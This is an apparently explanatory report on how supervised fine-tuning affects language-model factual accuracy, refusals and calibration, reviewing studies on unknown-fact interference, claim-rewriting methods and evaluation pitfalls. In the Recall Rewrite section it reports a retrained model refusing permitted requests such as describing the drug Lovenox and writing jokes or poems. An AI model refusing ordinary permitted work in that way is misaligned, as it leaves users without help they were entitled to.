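A model that refuses every question has a recall of 100%, and a precision of 50% if half the questions are unanswerable, so neither figure is enough by itself. On the questions with a replaced noun, Becker and colleagues' retrained model refused more of the unanswerable questions than the model given ordinary SFT (a recall of 79.1% compared with 50.7%), but it also refused more of the answerable ones, and its precision was lower (62.6% compared with 67.7%).

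Tuning can improve both the recall and the precision of a model's refusals. The base version of Mistral 7B refused 7.7% of unanswerable questions and 6.2% of answerable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The instruction-tuned version refused 53.8% of unanswerable questions and 17.5% of answerable ones. With equal numbers of both kinds, precision (the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions) would have risen from 55% to 75%.

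Liu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for words of apology, denial or abstention, and found that this agreed closely with human judgement. But tuning changes a model's phrasing. A model that learns to open with "I'm sorry to hear that" before giving medical advice could be wrongly counted as refusing, so someone should read a sample of the responses counted as refusals from every checkpoint. Invented words are also easier to recognize as a problem than real but obscure facts, which the developer can cover by measuring the refusal rate on short factual questions.

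A model may also answer correctly but with too much or too little confidence. To measure calibration, the developer needs a confidence figure for each answer and sorts the answers into groups by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. With n_b answers in group b, out of N in total, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − mean confidence_b |, summed over all groups.

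Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and five with 50%, and is right three times in each group. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, so confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. But a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence has an ECE of zero, although its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The ECE also depends on how wide a range of confidence each group covers.

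The developer can obtain the confidence figure in several ways but has to use the same one throughout. Liu and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, because some suppliers do not reveal token probabilities. Singhal and colleagues sampled 41 answers to each exam question from Flan-PaLM and counted how many agreed. When they left out the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. Sampling also suits a base model, which may not follow a request to rate its confidence.

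Users mostly see only an answer's wording. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how confident answers sounded and corrected its ratings by hand. For five of eleven models, answers rated 4 for confidence were less accurate than answers rated 2. Apart from outright refusals, the models rarely expressed doubt in words unless instructed to.

### Faithfulness to a supplied text

How much a model knows is a poor guide to how well it keeps to a document. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, o3 scored 57.1% and GPT-5 scored 55.8% on questions answered from memory. On tasks that required a long answer based only on a supplied document, o3 scored 36.2% and GPT-5 scored 69.6%. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and come from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law.

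A model can appear faithful to a document simply because the document matches what the model learned in training. NQ-Swap, one of the tests that Hong and colleagues include, avoids this by replacing the right answer in the document with another name of the same kind, so a faithful model outputs the replacement. Another set, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the passage does not answer, for which the correct response is that the information is missing.

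For summaries, Hong and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. ROUGE-L is quick to compute but crude, because a summary that leaves out the word "not" can reverse the reference's meaning while sharing nearly all its words. A developer who cares about summaries should check the claims in them against the original document.

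### What experts should rate

Automatic checks miss much of what makes an answer inappropriate. In health, a clinician has to decide whether advice is safe and suits the person asking. The Med-PaLM evaluation form is still a useful example because it has separate questions for incorrect or inappropriate content, omissions, consensus and harm. It also has a question about content that is inaccurate or inapplicable for a particular group of patients. Clinicians found such content in 7.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers and 0.8% of Med-PaLM's, although the broader category of incorrect or inappropriate content appeared to rise.

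The form also had separate questions about correct and incorrect recall, because a long answer can show both. The share of answers with signs of correct recall rose from 76.3% to 95.4%. The harm ratings are based on a scale hospitals use to report incidents, and Singhal and colleagues caution that it may not transfer to written answers.

A claim can be irrelevant without being false. Min and colleagues had annotators label claims "irrelevant" if they did not belong in the biography. The annotators gave this label to about 14% of the claims by InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, and 15% of those by PerplexityAI, a search-based system. InstructGPT's irrelevant claims mostly built on earlier unsupported claims, while PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. A developer can add this label to a claim check and report the share of irrelevant claims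 separately from the share of false ones.

Raters should not know which checkpoint wrote an answer. Mixing some of the untuned model's answers into every later round also helps, since raters may become stricter or more lenient over the months. More than one person should rate at least part of the sample. Min and colleagues did this for 10% of their data and found agreement of 88% to 96%, depending on the model. The smaller the loss the developer wants to detect, the more answers the experts need to rate.

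### How automatic judges err

An automatic judge can make mistakes when it splits an answer into claims, before it checks any of them. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier claim checker, turned one description of Longwood House on St Helena into four overlapping claims, from "is a place" to "one of the best Napoleonic Museums in the world". An answer can therefore gain or lose several points for a single statement. FActScore's method sometimes extracts claims with an unexplained "his", which nobody can check without knowing whom it refers to.

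Missing evidence also makes accuracy hard to measure. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. They found 176 supported and 9 contradicted, while the results for the other 135 were inconclusive. VeriScore counts those 135 as unsupported, which gives a supported-claim rate of 55%. Becker and colleagues leave such claims out, which would raise the rate to 95%. Claims are thus often labeled "unsupported" because the search found nothing useful, and a model can appear to become less accurate when it starts including more obscure but true details.

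A judge can grade even short answers inconsistently. Haas and colleagues had one grade the same answers ten times and then read the cases where its grades varied most. These included approximate numbers, half-refusals and correct answers with extra information. Cheng and colleagues reduce random variation by averaging three grades per answer, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. When they compared their judge with human raters on image questions, the raters agreed with only 63.4% of the contradictions it reported, and it found 78.3% of those the raters had marked.

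*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures with human labels on conversations and question answering. GPT-4 matched the human labels most consistently. Its average score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.50 to 0.56, and its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across data sets. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of conversations but only 0.49 on another.

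For measures that give a graded score instead of a yes or no, Kulkarni and colleagues used a different agreement scale, on which chance is 0.50. One measure averaged exactly 0.50, and two others averaged 0.65 and 0.68. The measures also correlated weakly with one another, so two of them could easily disagree about which of two checkpoints is better. This was partly because Gemma models often declined to answer, which earned them low scores for overlap with the source text but good scores from GPT-4. The comparison shows how unreliable judgements of whole answers can be, but not how well claim checking works, because it did not include FActScore or VeriScore.

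A judge's errors are most misleading when tuning changes them. Suppose that 10% of a model's claims are false, and that the judge flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It then reports an error rate of 12.5%. If the model's style after tuning leads the judge to flag 8% of the true claims, the reported rate rises to 15.2%, even though the actual rate is still 10%. The automatic version of FActScore estimated overall scores with an error below 2%, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score. People should therefore check a random sample of the judge's decisions for every checkpoint.

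### What to hold fixed

The developer should write down the full procedure, including the items below, before the first run and repeat it without changes. One of these items, the chat template, is the pattern of markers that shows a tuned model where the user's message ends and its answer begins.

| Keep the same | Reason |
|---|---|
| Questions and reference answers | Corrections and accepted ranges change scores by themselves |
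| Written prompt and worked examples | Wording affects length and refusals as well as accuracy |
| Chat template | A missing or wrong marker can make a tuned model answer badly |
| Sampling settings, length limit, number of answers per question | Random sampling tends to produce more false content than always taking the likeliest token |
| Search access and evidence | Web results change; a saved copy of Wikipedia does not |
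| Judge model, exact version and prompt | A newer judge may apply a different standard |
| Rules for refusals, unsettled claims and K | The same answers can get very different scores |

Kulkarni and colleagues confirmed the effect of sampling in a comparison of five methods. The developer should name the dated version of the judge, as Haas and colleagues do with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, because a product name such as "GPT-4.1" is not specific enough. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the developer should also save every answer from every checkpoint. If the judge has to change, the new one can grade them all again. An open-weight judge on the developer's own machine avoids this problem, and Song and colleagues trained such models for both steps of VeriScore.

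### Testing a base model fairly

A base model may follow a bare question with more questions instead of answering it. If the grader counts that as a wrong answer, the next tuning stage will seem to add knowledge when it has only taught the model to reply. A few worked examples in the prompt, written as plain text, usually prevent this, and the developer can cut off the output where the model starts a new question. Singhal and colleagues gave worked examples to both PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Hong and colleagues tested base and tuned models with few or no examples and without further training.

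A base model copies more than the format of the examples in its prompt. If all of them are one line long, its answers will be short. If none of them shows a refusal, it may never refuse. The examples should resemble the answers the test calls for, and those for a test of refusals should include at least one refusal. Outputs that still contain no usable answer should be counted separately.

Tuned checkpoints are best tested both in plain text with worked examples, to compare them with the base model, and in the chat template, to measure the accuracy users will get. The chat-template results from the first checkpoint that can use the template become the baseline for later stages. A company that starts from a finished chat model needs only the chat template. If a prompt clearly suits one checkpoint better than another, the developer can also choose a separate prompt for each, as Jeong and colleagues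 did, and report those results alongside the ones from the shared prompt.

### Keeping test questions out of the tuning data

A model that has trained on the test questions can score higher on them without becoming more accurate. When tuning has several stages, the developer has to check for test questions in the prompts for preference tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the SFT examples. Data that another model generated also needs checking, since that model may reproduce questions from public tests.

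Searching for identical wording can miss overlap between training and test questions. If a random split had put half of SimpleQA's questions about Colombian municipalities into the training data, no question would have appeared twice, but the model would have been trained on questions very similar to those in the test. Haas and colleagues looked for near-duplicates by comparing question embeddings and then shared words, and read the closest word matches themselves. A developer can use the same procedure to compare test questions with tuning prompts. Dividing the material by subject or source document before anyone writes questions is safer still, because no article then supplies both training and test material.

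Public questions may have been in the base model's training text. This raises scores both before and after tuning, so it distorts comparisons between checkpoints less than it distorts absolute scores. Cheng and colleagues keep about half of their questions private to limit the problem, and developers can write some private questions too. Developers should also avoid using the final test set to choose training settings or pick the best of several checkpoints. If they do use it, part of the chosen checkpoint's score will come from luck on those particular questions.

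## Choosing training examples: the effect of facts the model does not know

The best-tested cause of accuracy loss in supervised fine-tuning is training on answers that contain unknown facts, meaning facts that the base model could not reliably recall. Even when such an answer is true, learning it can make the model lose other facts that it used to recall. It can also make the model more likely to invent details about unfamiliar subjects, as in the earlier example of the minor painter.

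### Sorting facts by what the model can recall

Most later work builds on an experiment from 2024. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on short factual questions made from Wikidata entries. To find out which answers the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the answer the model gave when it always took the likeliest token, plus 16 randomly sampled answers. This made 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four categories:

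| Category | Correct answers before tuning | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten likeliest answers | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some of the ten likeliest answers | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | None of the ten, but at least one sampled answer | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

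They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained the model on each for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By the last epoch, the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned before tuning.

Test accuracy was lower when the training set contained more unknown examples, and the difference grew as training went on. The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, removing the unknown examples from the set barely changed accuracy. After 50 epochs, however, training on a set with unknown examples gave much lower accuracy than training on the same set without them.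 Training for that long did little harm when every example was known.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. In a set with equal numbers of both, learning all the known examples adds 3.65 points to accuracy, and learning all the unknown ones subtracts 4.15. In the actual run with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best checkpoint to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from training, with a smaller coefficient of −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company.

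One training set consisted entirely of unknown facts. At its best checkpoint, the tuned model still correctly answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions, which the base model had got right with every set of worked examples. After 50 epochs, it answered only 55.8% of them correctly.

A developer need not keep only the best-known facts. Training on highly known facts gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for facts in the "maybe known" category. Training on the "maybe known" facts made the model better at facts it recalled only some of the time, and barely reduced its accuracy on those it knew well. An unfiltered mixture did about as well (43.5%) if training stopped early.

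Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". In the set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on attempted questions rose to 61.8% and stayed there through all 50 epochs. But the model attempted only 58.7% of the questions at the best checkpoint, so although it gave many fewer wrong answers, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%.

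The experiment covered one model and answers of a few words, so it did not test long answers, in which a single example can contain both known and unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also caution that early stopping may work less well for a mixture of many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

### Why learning new facts damages old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and asked what causes the loss. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on highly known facts that were not in the training set. Accuracy on the test facts reached 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were left out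 of training, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, lost 11 to 12 points compared with training on known facts only. Losses were greater on facts that the models recalled less reliably, at 18 to 21 points in all three models.

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. The first is behavioral. The model learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact, because every training example has an answer. The second is limited capacity, where new facts push out old ones as the model's storage fills up. They favored the third, interference, where learning a new fact disturbs old facts about similar subjects.

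To separate these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with a million random labels it never fell by more than 4. Either limited capacity or a general habit of answering should have caused similar losses in both cases.

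A finer test used 10,000 invented places per condition and mixed random fragments into the realistic names. The more closely the base model's internal representation of the names resembled that of real cities, the more the model forgot:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two fragments replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
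| Realistic, one fragment replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a vector kₓ, each answer y has a vector u_y, and the memory scores an answer by how strongly the subject's vector calls it up. Suppose training teaches the new fact that subject j has answer a. To a first approximation, one training step changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

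δ = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨kⱼ, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product of two vectors. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. If enough such changes add up, Greece overtakes Italy. The formula predicts which new facts will do more damage, but not how much.

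The experiment is good evidence that interference causes forgetting. It is weaker evidence about why models invent facts, because the held-out set contained only facts that the model knew well before tuning. A model could learn to guess about obscure people while keeping everything it knew about famous ones, and this test would not detect the guessing. Both explanations may therefore be right, with interference causing the forgetting and learned guessing causing the invention.

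If interference is the cause, limiting how far training changes the model's outputs should help. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained for one epoch on known facts, saved a frozen copy of the model as the "teacher", and then continued on all the facts with the loss

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + λ · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_θ).

The second term grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the teacher's, and λ sets its weight. Self-distillation cut the accuracy loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under standard SFT. Restraining the model's weights directly worked less well. Final held-out accuracy was 90.8% with self-distillation, 83.4% with the best LoRA setting and 78.0% with standard SFT.

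A developer can also train only some parts of the model. Attention layers pass information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. With only the attention layers trained, the small model learned the question format but just 1% of the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy ended at 93.1%. Kaplan and colleagues are inconsistent about how well this works in larger models. When discussing those models, they state that restricting training to the attention weights is not enough and that only one of the four attention matrices should change. A developer would have to test this on their own model.

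### The same effect in ordinary instruction data

Instruction data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set written by an OpenAI model. They had another language model turn the factual content of some examples into short questions, set 1,000 of these aside, and tested the 229 that the base model knew well. The percentages of correct answers after each epoch were:

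| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 82.1 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 82.1 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 81.7 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

The highest accuracy in any run was 86.9%, reached during standard SFT. Final accuracy was 7.4 points below that peak with standard SFT, 1.7 points below it with self-distillation and 0.9 points below it with attention-only training. The other two runs never reached 86.9%, but both ended above their own starting points.

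Standard SFT scored 2.6 points lower than the untuned model, a difference of only six questions out of 229. The drop from epoch 3 to epoch 5 is larger, at 17 questions, and so more convincing, but it still comes from one run of one small model. It is consistent with the controlled experiments, where accuracy rose and then fell as the model learned new facts.

The choice of checkpoint mattered as much as the training method. Kaplan and colleagues also measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers. With standard SFT, this score peaked at epoch 4, when factual accuracy was already 6.6 points lower than at epoch 3. A developer who picked the checkpoint by preference alone would have missed the most accurate one. At epoch 4, the judge preferred 50.5% of the answers after standard SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, compared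 with about 39% for the base model. Self-distillation therefore did not reduce apparent helpfulness, but attention-only training may have reduced it slightly. With 200 test instructions, differences of one or two points mean little.

### Removing unknown claims from long answers

Instead of restraining the training, a developer can take the unknown facts out of the examples. Becker and colleagues did this with Recall Rewrite, the method behind the retrained biography model described earlier. It works on separate claims, so one unknown detail does not condemn a whole answer. One of their examples is a short answer to the question "what is dark matter", and the method treats it as follows:

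1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and marks those that require knowledge. One claim is that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe.
2. GPT-5 mini writes five questions about the claim that make sense without the original prompt.
3. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answers each question twice. All ten answers give 27%.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. All ten contradict it.
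5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. Here the numbers are zero and five, so the claim is unknown.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claim, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. Here it deletes the sentence with the percentage and keeps the definition.

The deleted claim is true. The base model had confused its figure with dark matter's 27% share of the universe's total mass and energy. Recall Rewrite tests only what the model can recall, so it can delete true claims and keep false ones that the model firmly "remembers".

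The method also misjudges some claims. In another example, the base model gave the right year for Warsaw becoming the Polish capital in nine of ten answers. But the questions also asked for the city, and three of them got a wrong one, so the method removed the claim. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed from the whole dataset, 19% had no contradicting answer and failed only because too few answers supported them.

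### How much the share of known claims matters

Becker and colleagues then tested whether unknown claims cause the problem. They made three versions of the training data from the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. Of the claims that needed factual knowledge, one version kept only known claims, another kept only unknown claims, and the third had equal numbers of both. All three kept the claims that needed no factual knowledge. The tests were the set of 500 biography requests and WildHalu, which asks about 500 real people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page.

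| Known claims in training answers | 100% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per training answer | 16.5 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| WildHalu: supported-claim rate | 84.7% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| WildHalu: supported claims | 5,418 | 5,806 | 4,458 |
| WildHalu: refusals | 97 | 45 | 22 |
| Biographies: supported-claim rate | 51.8% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Biographies: supported claims | 2,679 | 4,268 | 3,680 |
| Biographies: refusals | 214 | 13 | 4 |

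Training only on known claims clearly gave the most reliable answers. But reducing the share of known claims from 50% to 0% changed the supported-claim rate by less than half a point on either test. If each additional unknown claim did the same harm, as in Gekhman and colleagues' formula, this reduction should have lowered the rate about as much as the reduction from 100% to 50% did.

Perhaps the damage levels off once a model has been trained on enough answers that go beyond its knowledge. Another possible reason is that only the fully known version has a consistent rule for when to refuse. Its training answers give details the model can recall, or refuse when too little is left. The other two versions mix refusals with many answers full of details the model cannot recall. The training answers also differed in length, and shorter answers tend to contain safer claims, which could have hidden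 further damage in the version with no known claims.

The experiment compared only three versions of the data, so it cannot show what share of unknown claims begins to cause damage. In the original data, about 21% of the claims that required knowledge were unknown to the model, and nobody has tested whether cutting that share to 10% would help. The original answers gave slightly lower supported-claim rates (76.6% on WildHalu and 36.0% on biographies) than the version with no known claims. That version had shorter answers and included 302 refusals, so shorter answers and refusals must account for part of the improvement from Recall Rewrite.

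The refusals in the Recall Rewrite training data affect the supported-claim rate more on biographies than on WildHalu. When Becker and colleagues reduced them from 302 to 100, the tuned model refused 66 biography requests instead of 252, and its supported-claim rate on biographies fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. On WildHalu, where refusals were rarer, the rate fell only from 84.2% to 82.8%.

Because of these refusals, the fairest comparison again uses only the questions that both models answered. On the 248 biographies that both wrote, the average answer had 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims after ordinary SFT, and 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims after Recall Rewrite. The supported-claim rate rose from about 49% to 56%, a much smaller rise than the 20 points in the overall figures. In the same comparison on WildHalu, it rose from about 79% to 84%. Recall Rewrite made the answers themselves more reliable,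 but they also contained fewer true facts.

Some of the refusals were plainly unhelpful. The retrained model refused to describe Lovenox, an anti-clotting drug, although the model given ordinary SFT made 21 claims about it, all of them true. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Becker and colleagues trace this to the rewriting step, which turned harmless examples into refusals, including seven from which it removed no claims. Forbidding refusals in such cases would be an easy fix.

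### Cheaper ways to keep training within the model's knowledge

Recall Rewrite requires questioning the base model about every claim. FLAME (Lin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step. If a prompt calls for factual knowledge, the developer shows the base model a few similar examples and uses its answer in place of the human one. UNIT (Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the human answer but removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. Becker and colleagues compared FLAME and UNIT with Recall Rewrite and with Evidence Rewrite, their own extension of FLAME, which checks the base model's answers against Wikipedia and keeps only supported claims.

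| Training answers | WildHalu: supported-claim rate | Supported claims | Biographies: supported-claim rate | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 8,059 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 8,111 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

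The last column counts refusals of biography requests.

In this comparison, FLAME had lower supported-claim rates than ordinary SFT. When a base model lacks a fact, it invents one, and FLAME then trains it on the invention. A model with four billion weights probably invents more than a larger one. The full FLAME method also includes preference tuning, which Becker and colleagues left out, so their result applies only to the supervised part.

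UNIT looks more attractive than its position in the middle of the table suggests, because it raised the supported-claim rate by reducing false claims while leaving the number of true claims almost unchanged. We calculate from these figures that false claims fell by about a quarter on WildHalu and a third on biographies. Recall Rewrite removed more false claims but also lost many true ones. However, UNIT's probabilities depend on a claim's wording and position, and its effect on refusals was mixed. Compared with the model given ordinary SFT, the UNIT model refused more unanswerable questions in two of the three UnknownBench groups, but fewer in the group about invented concepts (37.7% compared with 43.9%).

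*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) changes the loss and leaves the training answers as they are. It scores each sentence of an answer for the risk that its facts lack support, and penalizes the factual tokens in risky sentences. For a token with probability p and risk α, the penalty is −α · log(1 − p). With α = 1, the penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 at a probability of 0.1, so it mainly discourages high confidence in these tokens. PRISM applies it only where the example's token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after the intended reduction in its probability.

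The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen 3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen 3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain for the smallest model is hard to distinguish from chance, particularly since a weaker penalty lowered its score to 73.7. All three tests either give the model passages or check its output against a supplied text. They measure whether the model uses a text correctly, but are a poor measure of whether it can still recall facts without one.

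### Borrowed phrases and wrong answers

A training example can also cause errors on a different question. Ghosh and colleagues found in 2024 that when an instruction-tuned model wrote something false, the false words often came from a training example on a similar subject. A model tuned on an answer about one medicine might give that medicine's dose when asked about a related one. This fits the interference that Kaplan and colleagues later measured. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts.

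Borrowing was more common after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, LoRA with 1,000 examples gave more factual answers than full fine-tuning with 326,000, as rated by GPT-4. Kaplan and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for LoRA, but they trained until the model had learned about 95% of the unknown facts. LoRA seems to protect a model mainly by slowing the learning of new facts, so the protection shrinks if training continues long enough.

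In the examples that Ghosh and colleagues show, training on shorter, simpler answers also helped. The model replied briefly and was less prone to add the invented details mentioned earlier. To check for borrowing, a developer can take false claims from the tuned model's answers and look for the same names, numbers or phrases in training examples on similar subjects.

Wrong answers in the training data are a separate problem, because a claim can be false whether or not the base model would have produced it. Comparing FLAME with Evidence Rewrite gives some idea of how much they reduce accuracy. Both start from answers written by the base model, but Evidence Rewrite removes the claims that Wikipedia does not support. Its supported-claim rate was about 7 points higher on WildHalu and 8 on biographies. Other changes may explain some of this gain, since GPT-4o mini rewrote the remaining claims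 into new answers and the base model had been asked for longer drafts. Without the longer drafts, the gain was 6 points on WildHalu and 4 on biographies.

A check for truth and a check for recall cannot replace each other. A recall check would pass the advice to put butter on a burn if the base model had learned it from the web, and a truth check would pass an accurate but obscure statistic that the model has never learned. For medical or legal data, an expert should at least review a sample of the claims that the base model recalls most consistently, because no method that relies on the model's own knowledge will catch an error among them.

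### Choosing a remedy

Early stopping is a sensible first step because it requires no change to the data. The developer saves a checkpoint after every epoch, or more often in a short run, and tests each one on facts that the base model knew. This requires extra testing, and if the most accurate checkpoint comes early, its style may be less polished. Early stopping may also not be enough for long answers. Becker and colleagues trained for only five epochs, no longer than Gekhman and colleagues' best stopping points, and still found a clear advantage for known claims.

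Filtering out whole examples works well if each contains a single fact, but it wastes data when answers are long. In Becker and colleagues' data, about a third of the 3,467 processed examples had no unknown claim, so a strict filter would have discarded the rest, along with what the model could have learned from them about format and style. Gentler filters can lower factual accuracy. NOVA, which selects examples by how familiar they are to the model, raised the factual average of Qwen 3 8B in Xu and colleagues' tests from 73.0 to 74.9 but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.5 to 67.2.

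Rewriting keeps more of each example but requires a strong second model. Recall Rewrite cost $44 for 3,468 examples, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, the 2.15 million examples in the second SFT round of Olmo 3 Instruct would cost about $27,000 to rewrite, not counting the computation for the base model's answers. The rewritten data also suits only the base model that answered the questions, so a developer who switches base models has to repeat the work.

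The greater harm from rewriting may be that the model learns to leave out important facts. If the base model cannot recall that a burn should be cooled for 20 minutes, Recall Rewrite will delete the time from the training answer, and the tuned model may learn to give burn advice without it. A missing date in a biography is usually better than a wrong one, but in medicine an omission can be as dangerous as an error, so an expert should review which claims the method removes before training starts.

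Self-distillation avoids this loss because the training answers stay complete. The developer has to keep a second copy of the model in memory, run it on every training batch, and choose λ. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, a larger λ protected old facts better but made the model learn new ones more slowly. Training only the attention layers needs fewer computing resources and suits a developer who wants to change the style of answers without adding facts. Neither method teaches the model to refuse, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether either one makes the model invent less about unfamiliar subjects. The 2026 experiments with these methods used models with at most eight billion weights, so the benefits for much larger models are uncertain.

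If users need facts that the base model lacks, such as a hospital's current drug list, SFT is a poor way to supply them. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval, in which a search finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, or further training on large amounts of text. With retrieval, someone has to keep the collection up to date, every prompt becomes longer, and a failed search leaves the model without the fact it needs. If the model will use retrieval, its training examples should also include passages, so that it practices taking details from the prompt instead of producing them from memory. The example answers have to agree with those passages. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work on climate questions, in which removing training answers that strayed from the supplied text made the tuned model more faithful.

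## Checking the model after supervised instruction tuning

After supervised instruction tuning, the developer repeats the tests on the new checkpoint and compares the results with the base model's. Published results differ on whether tuning makes a model more or less accurate, mostly because of the choice of task and differences between tuning runs. Calibration usually gets worse after broad instruction tuning, even when accuracy improves. Tuning also makes small models more likely to accept false information from a user.

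### Comparisons that found losses

The largest early losses appeared in *Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023), which tested models on trick medical exam questions. Some prompts suggested a randomly chosen answer as the correct one, some replaced the right option with "None of the above", and others contained nonsense questions. Llama 2 70B averaged 72.3% as a base model and 11.3% as a chat model. The 13B version fell from 55.2% to 21.0% and the 7B version from 42.9% to 17.8%, while Falcon 40B and MPT 7B lost only about seven points each.

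Formatting errors explain a small part of the drop. The models had to reply in a format that a program could read, and 41.1% of the 70B chat model's replies to the suggested-answer questions were unreadable. Excluding these would raise its accuracy on that test to at most 23%, still far below the base model's 42.2%. On the nonsense questions, every reply was readable, but accuracy still fell from 97.3% to 5.5%.

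Med-HALT also tested whether models could recall the titles or links of research articles, and all three Llama chat models did better than their base models. These scores are hard to trust, because Falcon 40B scored exactly 40.46% on three different memory tests and MPT 7B scored the same on one of them. Two unrelated models are unlikely to recall exactly the same share of articles, so the scoring probably gave credit for a stock reply. Med-HALT is good evidence that the Llama chat models handled misleading questions badly, but not that they had lost medical knowledge.

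In 2024, Hong and colleagues described a milder pattern, in which tuning improved faithfulness but did not reliably improve factuality. The table shows how many points each tuned model's average scores were above or below its base model's.

| Base model | Tuned model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
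| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
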